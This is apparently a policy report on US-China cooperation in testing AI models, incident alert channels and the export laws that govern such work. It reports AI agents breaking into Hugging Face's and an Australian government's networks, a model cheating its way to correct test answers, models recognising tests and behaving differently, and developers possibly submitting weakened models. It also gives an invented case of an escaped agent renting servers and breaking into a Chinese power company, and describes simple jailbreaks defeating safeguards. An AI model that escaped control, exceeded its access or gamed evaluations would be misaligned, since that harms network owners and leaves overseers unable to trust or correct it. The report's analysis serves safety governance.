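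CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and found that the model helped with building cyberattacks and answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models. People who run any open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

Chinese companies have responded to the American assessments by publishing competing figures. Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Some commentators see the American assessments as a weapon. In September 2026 the Chinese site Huxiu published a translation of an American think tank's report, which recommended that the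 US government assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The editors' introduction described the security threats in the report as arguments for suppressing China.

Chinese authorities also examine American products. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

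### Can a test serve safety and competition at once?

CAISI is supposed to both test AI for dangers and help America compete. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assessing "the state of international SI competition" and ensuring that America dominates international standards. Its first report on DeepSeek covered cost and adoption as well as security, although being expensive or unpopular doesn't make a model more dangerous.

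Congress also treats testing as part of the rivalry. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. In the same report, it described Chinese open-weight models as a strategy to make other countries dependent.

A tester with an interest in the result can still be right, and outsiders can sometimes check. ExploitBench is public, and so are the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The British and American testers scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and said this was more than double its predecessor's score. These figures are compatible, even though Z.ai wanted to advertise its model and the Americans wanted to know how much of a threat it was. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute also found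 GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as the previous model at writing attack code.

This works less well for private tests, which CAISI also uses, because the Chinese cannot repeat them. The competitive motive may also affect what a tester chooses to measure, even if every measurement is accurate.

The larger difficulty is that the results could be used against the developer. Around the time of the Kimi K3 test, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training on that model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the test results support such allegations. A copied model might well be weak at hacking if the original refused to answer questions about it, but there are other explanations. Whatever the explanation, a Chinese company considering giving a model to American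 testers would have to expect that the results might be used to support sanctions.

Testing can therefore serve both purposes as long as the testers don't need the rival's help. Once they do, the competitive purpose gives the rival a good reason to refuse. A separate unit that kept its results out of trade disputes might get more cooperation, but Chinese companies would have to believe the rest of the government's promise to respect that limit.

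### What can go wrong with a shared test

Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may work to raise their scores on a difficult test, which is welcome if the test measures resistance to misuse. But if it measures skill at designing a pathogen, it gives anyone who wants that skill a way to track their progress. The questions can also end up in a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory more than ability.

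A model may also reach correct answers by cheating. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had done this for some of its answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Testers who counted only correct answers would have overrated the model's hacking ability and might have missed that it breaks rules.

A company could also deceive evaluators by submitting a weaker version of its model, or one trained to fail at dangerous tasks. If it later publishes the weights, anyone can compare a digital fingerprint of the published file with one taken during the test. This check is impossible if the weights stay private, and even a match would not rule out a stronger model that the company never submitted.

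Finally, models increasingly recognise tests. In experiments in 2025, leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. A tidy puzzle or an invented company with one obvious secret can reveal that a scenario is a test. Recognising a test does limited harm to measurements of what a model can do, unless the model deliberately does badly. It does much more harm to measurements of what a model tends to do, because the model may behave well only because it detects signs of a test.

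The more widely a test is shared, the more likely it is to end up in the training data of later models, which makes it easier for them to recognize. Testers can keep some tasks secret or make them resemble ordinary work. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test, but this requires the weights, which the leading American developers keep private.

### Sealed test rooms

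A private test environment would let one country test another's model while keeping both the questions and the model secret. The test would run on a sealed computer, and only an agreed result would come out. Bucknall and colleagues report that early demonstrations have kept test data private. According to NIST, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit that took part in the earlier British demonstration.

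This would suit a test with clear right answers. It would not show that the model being tested was the company's best, and the result itself might be sensitive. Both sides would also have to trust the computer and its chips.

The more completely a sealed computer protects secrets, the less testers can rely on its scores. Testers usually catch cheating by reading what the model did, step by step. If only a score leaves the computer, they cannot see whether the model solved the problem or found a shortcut. Elicitation also suffers, because testers improve their prompts by studying failures. The partners could let a few inspectors read a sample of the records, but this would give up some secrecy.

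### Comparing checks before release

Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices would begin with procedures. He also wants the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

The United States and China test models differently. American developers submit to government tests voluntarily. In 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). China's tests are compulsory, but Sheehan explains that its early AI rules were about controlling information online. Chinese officials therefore know more about making companies comply, while American officials probably know more about testing for hacking and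 weapons knowledge.

Chinese companies have started to check for those dangers themselves. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms had helped test the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

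The safeguards were still weak after the delay. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for a neutral party to repeat the tests, but an exchange of testing practices ought to uncover cases like this, where a developer says it has added several layers of protection and simple techniques still defeat them.

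Officials could compare a good deal without discussing any particular model: how early testing starts before a release, whether testers see the model without its safeguards, and who can order a delay. They could also agree on what to do with a worrying result. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American testers published their findings on July 23, among them that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks. Moonshot still had up to four days to change its plans, but the governments had no agreed procedure for raising the matter.

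Xiao proposes a technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss evaluation methods and expectations for testing before release. Experts could meet online or in third countries, where they might worry less about losing a visa or embarrassing their employers. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Washington is unlikely to promise that, so the group would need to be able to meet even in the week after a new chip restriction.

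### Which steps could continue in a crisis?

People could keep using published research and open software in almost any circumstances, because they don't need anyone's permission. American tests of Chinese open-weight models would also continue and probably become more common, although they might be used mainly as evidence against China. Testing would become much harder if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

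If relations worsened, joint tests and access to unreleased models would probably stop first, because they reveal the most and both governments have to consent each time. But a country that had already explained an elicitation method couldn't stop its rival from using it.

The exchange of practices before release falls somewhere between these. The meetings could easily lapse, as they did after Geneva, but what each side had learned about the other's procedures would stay useful for perhaps a year or two, until the rules or the models had changed too much.

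The two countries could prepare for such a break by copying the international network's first exercise while relations are tolerable. Each would run the same public tasks on the same two old open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, then compare scores and track down the reasons for any differences. The exercise would reveal nothing about either country's best models. It would show whether a score of 32 percent means the same in Washington and Beijing, so that each country could interpret the other's published results even when their officials were not speaking.

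## Could an incident channel work between governments that distrust each other?

If relations turn bad, two governments can put off comparing test results for a few months, but a warning that an AI agent from one country is loose in the other's networks has to be sent right away.

Incident reporting can mean routine reports or urgent alerts. In a routine report, a company or government describes what went wrong so that others can avoid the same mistake. The report can leave out the victim's name, and it is still useful a month later. An urgent alert is meant to keep a foreign government from mistaking a fault for an attack, so it has to arrive before that government decides how to respond, even if the sender still knows very little. A delay of even a day may make it useless. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* separates the two and proposes a standing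 dialogue that would share information routinely, agree on procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards.

### What went wrong in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during internal tests, as Biddle recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). The best-known break-in came in July, when OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) puts the number of agents at 700. Xiao writes that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the intrusion. Neither government arranged this help.

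OpenAI also said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Hugging Face and the Australian government had little reason to suspect an American attack, but a Chinese ministry that found the same agent in its own statistics might well have suspected one.

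Another mistake in the spring of 2026 did involve China. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, Biddle writes, citing CNN. An incident channel would probably have helped little. The error arose inside the American government, and the people acting on it didn't know there was an incident to report. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but would have had little reason to believe a denial. A channel is better suited to faults that cross a border and the other side can see for itself.

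### From the company to the other capital

A government can't warn another about an AI accident that its own companies haven't noticed or reported. In nuclear arms control, the government that sends a notification also owns the missile. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that private companies hold the facts about frontier AI, while American oversight is mostly voluntary. Some of the year's break-ins came to light only months later, and some only because the companies reported themselves.

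The company then has to tell its government. Several places now have rules that could supply a channel with information, but these rules were written for other purposes and their deadlines vary widely.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a public safety authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |
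| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours |
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Companies that signed it to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents (in force since November 2025) | Network operators to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators, if the incident is serious enough |

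The American deadlines suit routine reporting much better than alerts. The definitions are also narrow. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count too, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody might therefore fall outside the law. The reports go to state officials, who don't deal with Beijing. California may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to.

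China's deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to harm to networks and data, whatever the cause. It is less clear that a Chinese company would have to report that its own agent was damaging someone else's network abroad.

Once officials know about the incident, they have to decide whether to tell the other side. China may well be slower to decide. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". American officials could also be slow, because the company's lawyers, the intelligence agencies and the White House might all want a say.

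The office then sends the message, and someone at the other end has to read it, understand it and reply. Finally, one side shuts the system down if it can, and the other repairs its networks and, with luck, doesn't retaliate.

### An invented case

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent. It escapes from the test environment, rents servers in Singapore and breaks into a power company in southern China that also supplies a naval base. Nobody ordered the agent to do this; it is looking for more computing power to finish its task. The hours below count from the escape.

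| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent escapes |
| 5 | It enters the Chinese power company's network |
| 7 | The power company notices an intruder |
| 8 | The power company reports it to the authorities |
| 9 | The American company notices that the agent is missing |
| 11 | The company telephones Washington |
| 14 | American officials decide to warn China |
| 15 | The message arrives in Beijing |

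Even though everyone in this scenario behaves well, Chinese officials still face an unexplained break-in near a naval base for seven hours. If the American company took the full 72 hours that New York's law will allow, Washington would hear at hour 81. If the company judged that neither California's definition nor any other rule applied, it might not report at all.

China could close some of the gap. At hour 8 Beijing could ask whether the intruder was American. Washington wouldn't know, but it could say so and start telephoning companies, which might well help the company that had lost the agent find it sooner than it would by itself. The Fudan University scholar Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. An official can send the last of these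 messages within minutes, and it gives the other side a reason to wait.

Even so, no message can help in the first few seconds of an incident. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to something suspicious, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. A rule like hers would keep the exchange slow enough for an alert to help. The stakes could be very high because, as Al-Sayed notes, the 2022 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

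A useful alert would need several parts, and most of them give something away.

| What Washington sends | What Beijing can do with it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escaped from a test and nobody ordered the break-in | Hold back from retaliating | An American company lost control of a model |
| Network addresses and files that identify the agent | Find it, remove it and check the story | How the company's agents work |
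| The software flaw it used | Close the hole | A flaw that American spies may want to keep for themselves |
| What it may do next | Protect the systems most at risk | How capable an unreleased model is |
| A named contact and the time of the next message | Avoid reading a pause as hostile | Very little |

Washington might be tempted to say nothing. The agent might delete itself, or Chinese defenders might never work out where it came from, and by sending an alert Washington would admit to a rival an embarrassing failure that could have stayed private. The company could face lawsuits. Intelligence officials might object to giving up the software flaw. Lim and Kok report that in September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of copying American models. Officials would therefore also have to explain why they were sending China details of an unreleased one.

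If the countries were reversed, there might be nobody to send the alert. China's leading developers publish their weights, so an agent built on a Chinese model could be running on a criminal's computer in a third country. The developer couldn't see it, so Beijing would know no more than Washington. China could still help by explaining how the model tends to behave, although American testers could download it and test it themselves.

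### Would Beijing believe it?

A government that was attacking could also claim to have had an accident. How far an alert should change the receiver's mind therefore depends on how often an attacker would send one, compared with a government that had a real accident. The receiver can calculate the change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The numbers here are invented.

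Say Chinese officials think at first that there is a 30 percent chance the break-in was an accident. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80 percent of real accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 20 percent of real attacks. Once an alert arrives, the chance of an accident is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 percent

If they distrust Washington enough to expect a false alert to accompany 60 percent of attacks, the figure is only 36 percent, so the message has hardly changed their minds.

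A detailed alert can help convince Beijing that an intrusion was an accident. An attacker who hands over the intruder's addresses, its files and the flaw it used ruins the attack. Chinese engineers can also test the information by blocking the addresses and seeing whether the intruder stops. If only 5 percent of attacks would come with an alert that detailed, and Washington would still send one after 80 percent of accidents, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 87 percent. So the details Washington would most like to leave out are the ones most likely to make Beijing believe the rest. An attacker might still sacrifice one intrusion to hide a better one, so the defenders have good reason to keep looking for others.

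An incident channel could make a government look guiltier when it stays silent. Without a channel, Beijing expects no message and can infer nothing from silence. Once it expects an alert after 80 percent of accidents, silence lowers its estimate of the chance that an incident was accidental from 30 percent to about 10 percent. A government that sets up a channel and then fails to use it, perhaps because a company was slow to report, could therefore look worse than one with no channel. This is a reason to send the brief "under investigation" message early, and to fix domestic reporting rules as well as the channel.

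### Lines that worked and lines nobody answered

The Soviet embassy in Washington once relied on a telegraph messenger to carry its urgent messages, according to Lawfare. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that looked dangerously slow, and in June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link over two teleprinter circuits. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but the memorandum didn't require either to reply. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so both sides knew the link worked.

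The hotline had its first serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that their only purpose was to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt. Few precedents for an AI alert are closer, because the Soviets could see what looked like an attack and the Americans explained it before anyone reacted.

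A less famous agreement from 1971 is closer still in its wording. It sets out a threshold and a duty to act in a couple of sentences. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless.

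American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, buzzing and occasionally hitting one another before the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The agreement barred crews from actions such as aiming guns at the other side's ships as if to attack. It also required the navies to exchange information about collisions through their attachés and to meet every year to review incidents. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, even as Washington cut off much other cooperation. The naval officers faced a practical problem every month, and they could discuss it without their leaders having to agree about Afghanistan.

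The precedent for accidents is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet government had said nothing for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Under the convention, a country must notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send significant radiation across a border. It must give the accident's time, place and nature, and later its likely cause and the expected path of the release. Members, including the United States and China, each keep a contact point that is always available.

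The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident relies on the country concerned to report an accident. Japan alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but the Russian authorities denied any accident there. Hiding a radiation release is risky because neighbouring countries can measure the radiation and often work out where it came from. An AI agent in a foreign network also leaves traces, but they may not show whether anyone sent it on purpose.

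The record between the United States and China is much worse. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries also have a telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. China did not use it when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, or during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023.

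China didn't take Washington's call in 1999, when the United States said it had hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, or in 2023, when a Chinese balloon caused the crisis. Unwillingness to admit fault can't explain the 1999 refusal. Freeman's account of the bureaucracy fits both cases better, since an official who answers before the leadership has a position takes a personal risk. Beijing also seems to have come to treat answering as a favour it can withhold to show displeasure.

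That suggests why the older lines did better. By 1967 a near-war had frightened both superpowers, and neither wanted another. Their link went directly to the leaders, so no junior official had to decide whether to answer. The naval meetings continued because the officers had plenty to discuss in ordinary years. The US-China lines have had neither advantage, because they were meant for emergencies, when someone in Beijing had to choose to talk to the Americans.

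Godek and Elmgren take the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 as their model because it shows that the US and Chinese militaries can keep up regular talks on a narrow subject. But China cancelled the agreement's meetings after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed only in 2024. The agreement is a fair model for routine reporting, which can survive such a gap, but a poor one for alerts, which may be needed while meetings are suspended.

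### What the US-China channel still lacks

By mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes, the two governments had not said who would staff their incident channel, what kind of incident would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, and they had not published a response time. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks it makes more sense to judge it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other) than as arms control.

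Christopher LaRoche made the sharpest criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes's summary, he cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But he argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for which incidents deserve notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so they could still misread a technical event as an attack. In the invented case, Beijing might get a prompt, truthful message but not know whether Washington was reporting a nuisance or an emergency.

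Several proposals partly answer him. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, misbehaves, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. They would sort messages into three tiers, each with its own procedures, and limit the channel to technical facts.

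Their threshold would probably exclude the Australian break-in, and perhaps the one at Hugging Face. That seems right for an alert line, which would lose its urgency if it carried every failed test. But other developers could learn the most from these incidents, so the routine reports should include them.

Karson and Koh would also use a different forum for incidents that one state clearly blames on the other, and would keep questions of blame off the line altogether. That second rule is harder to apply than it looks, because at hour 8 of the invented case, Chinese officials want to ask whether they are dealing with an accident or an attack. When Washington replies that the agent escaped from an American test, it settles who was responsible. The line could exclude later arguments about blame, but it has to allow that one question.

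| What is missing | A proposed answer | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Officials must judge this before they know much |
| Staff | Diplomats backed by AI testers or regulators (Karson and Koh), or emergency contact points in the relevant agencies (Xiao) | The companies know the most and have no seat |
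| Response time | None of these proposals sets one | Chinese officials may wait for their leaders |
| Duties | Voluntary notification (Karson and Koh), then a joint review (Godek and Elmgren) | Either side can stay silent |

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want delegations to the wider AI talks to pair senior officials with technical experts. An alert line needs the same mixture, since a diplomat may not understand the message and an engineer may not have permission to answer it. Godek and Elmgren would bring industry representatives into some of the working groups. Al-Sayed goes further and thinks the channel would be pointless without regulation that holds companies accountable for their failures. That seems too strong, because a company might well call Washington voluntarily if its agent were out of control in China, though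 a government that relies on voluntary reports will sometimes learn of incidents too late.

Some of the people closest to these proposals doubt that better procedures will be enough. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism is easily achievable but that the two countries may not use it well. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He thinks the governments don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. There is some sign that they do, since China's 2025 national emergency plan, as Karson and Koh point out, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If both governments want the channel for their own protection, neither can easily demand concessions from the other in return for joining.

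The lack of an agreed response time may be the easiest gap to close. The governments could agree that whoever is on duty will acknowledge every message within half an hour, and that an acknowledgement means only that the message has arrived. If leaders approved this rule before a crisis, nobody in Beijing would need permission to acknowledge a message during one. Substantive answers could still take hours.

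They could also test the line every day, as Washington and Moscow did. If one side stopped answering during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, the other would know at once that the line was down and could look for another way to send a warning before it needed to.

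## What laws and hosts could protect the work?

Anyone who sends a rival a test method, or the files that identify an escaped agent, has to obey export controls, sanctions and data laws. Officials wrote few of these with AI safety in mind. The International Space Station had exemptions that specifically mentioned the station or government space cooperation. No exemption specifically mentions AI safety work between the United States and China, but more general exemptions already cover much of it.

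### What American law allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, does not restrict most academic research. Its rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) exempts results that researchers intend to publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The rule also treats sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author as part of publishing it. An American professor can therefore write a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua University on how to detect deception in models, and the two can exchange drafts.

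The exemption doesn't cover unpublished tools that a company lends the researchers for their study, or results the researchers decide to keep private, so BIS can still control both. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it, though BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that research intended for publication needs no licence. Berkeley Lab, a government laboratory in California, warns its staff that they lose the exemption if they agree to limit which nationalities can join the team. A project that excludes some foreigners as a precaution may therefore need more licences than an open one.

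Much ordinary testing software can probably go to a Chinese university without a licence, even if it is unpublished. It matters more whether the partner is on the BIS Entity List, because organisations on the list need a licence to receive anything under BIS's control. In 2025 BIS added Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy had helped host a well-known international meeting on AI safety the year before. An American can still send either of them a published paper, but would need a licence to send an unpublished test.

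The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* goes further and states that the exemption doesn't cover any collaboration with listed parties. The BIS rule on fundamental research doesn't mention the partner's identity, so this guidance looks stricter than the law requires. But a professor who needs a university lawyer's approval will probably follow the stricter version.

Treasury sanctions are harsher, since Americans can do almost no business with anyone on the department's main list. In July 2026 senior American officials said they might sanction Chinese AI companies for copying American models, according to a Chinese government statement translated by Sinocism (2026). If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, even an agreed exchange of test results with it could need a licence.

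Since 1988, Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials", such as books and papers. But this protection depends on how the Treasury interprets it. In 2003 the Treasury told the IEEE, an engineering society, that it needed a licence to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran, then reversed its position the next year.

In the United States, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so the main protection for those weights is now the companies' own secrecy.

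### What Chinese law allows

China keeps a catalogue of sensitive technologies. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies can't export the prohibited ones, need a licence to export the restricted ones, and can export anything else once they register the contract. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The ministries took comments until November 15.

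China's draft export controls would treat a model as sensitive if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft doesn't specify the assessments. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would completely ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data.

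The draft provides for the normal exchanges that the ministries promised to allow. It does not cover anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies could get automatic licences, issued almost as soon as they apply, for joint research that uses overseas resources, work on international standards and open-source releases of AI technology. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models over the internet.

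Hacking tests would be harder. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. A Chinese tester who wanted to compare serious hacking evaluations with an American might need both kinds of technology. EconoTimes reports that researchers at major Chinese laboratories are already asking whether the rules cover running a model on a foreign company's servers abroad, which some sealed tests would require.

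China also requires a security assessment before companies send "important data" abroad, although rules from 2024 exempt data generated in academic cooperation if it contains nothing important or personal. A 2021 regulation forbids anyone who finds a software flaw from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. So if an agent escaped from a Chinese company, the company might break the law by telling American officials which flaw the agent had used, and that detail would have to go through the Chinese government.

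Chinese blacklists can also stop the work. In August 2026 China barred everyone in the country from cooperating with seven American organisations, including one NGO, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. Such groups organise many of the unofficial meetings between the two countries.

### What an exemption would have to say

The United States has already written an exemption that could serve as a model. After BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies for fear of breaking the law. BIS tried a temporary licence, then two narrower rules, but companies still held back.

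In July 2024 BIS took standards work outside export controls. Under the rule, anyone can share technology or software with a listed organisation if it is for a standard that has been or will be published, or for checking whether products meet a standard (BIS 2024). The technology has to be low-level, with an exception for some encryption. BIS gave the example of the UN's civil aviation body, where American and Russian regulators both work on safety standards.

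Both countries' exemptions mainly protect work that everyone will eventually see. A common definition of an AI incident would probably qualify today, and a standard way of reporting test scores might too. But a private set of test questions would not, because publishing the questions would ruin the test. The most useful parts of a joint evaluation or an incident alert often have to stay secret as well.

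An exemption for this more sensitive work would need to be quite specific:

| What it must name | For a US-China exchange on testing | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Comparing procedures, calibrating scores, explaining incidents | Lawyers treat each meeting as a possible violation |
| Participants | Certain institutes and companies, even if a government later blacklists them | A new listing removes a partner overnight |
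| Material | Test methods, software and results, but no weights or training methods | Companies use it for ordinary technology transfer |
| Laws | Export controls, sanctions and visas, and China's catalogue and data rules | One agency forbids what another allows |
| End | A fixed term, with notice before either side withdraws | Work stops halfway through a test |

Officials could easily cancel most of these protections. BIS didn't have to consult the public before it issued the standards rule, and could change it the same way. A president could impose new sanctions. An act of Congress would be harder to cancel, but someone would have to persuade Congress to pass it. China's ministries say they will keep adjusting their catalogue as technology develops.

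There is an unusual opportunity for an exemption on the American side, because Treasury Secretary Bessent, the official most likely to want one, already helps write the rules. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November chip restrictions. But Bessent could also offer to suspend the exemption the next time he wanted a concession on soybeans.

### Where the two sides could meet

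Only direct talks between the governments can commit either of them to anything. Kyle Chan said at a Brookings event in October that a "green light from the top in China" matters, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). With that approval, Chinese experts and officials can take part without guessing whether they are allowed to. But leaders can also withdraw it, as the long gap after the Geneva talks showed.

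A third country can keep people meeting during such a gap. In April 2025, during the tariff war, more than 100 researchers met in Singapore, which is on good terms with both the United States and China. They included people from leading American laboratories, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and they agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus.

Singapore would be a less convenient place for shared computers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips there unless they are for American-owned companies, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres abroad also face new limits if they supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A cluster for joint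 safety research might fall under both restrictions, so it would need its own exemption.

Scientific panels require less from governments. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report. They published the second edition in February 2026 with China's backing, although the United States declined to back it.

The United Nations panel is newer. Its 40 scientists serve as individuals, and their job is to summarise research on non-military AI each year. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, but the panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members.

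Track two means talks between experts who don't represent their governments. Senior scientists from China and the West have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Members include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. At their third meeting, in Venice in 2024, they called for emergency agreements between states, proof from developers that their models stay within agreed limits, and independent funds for safety and verification research. The funds would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development, according to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Governments have not come close to that level of funding.

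| Host | Members | Output | Standing in 2026 | Has it survived a break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
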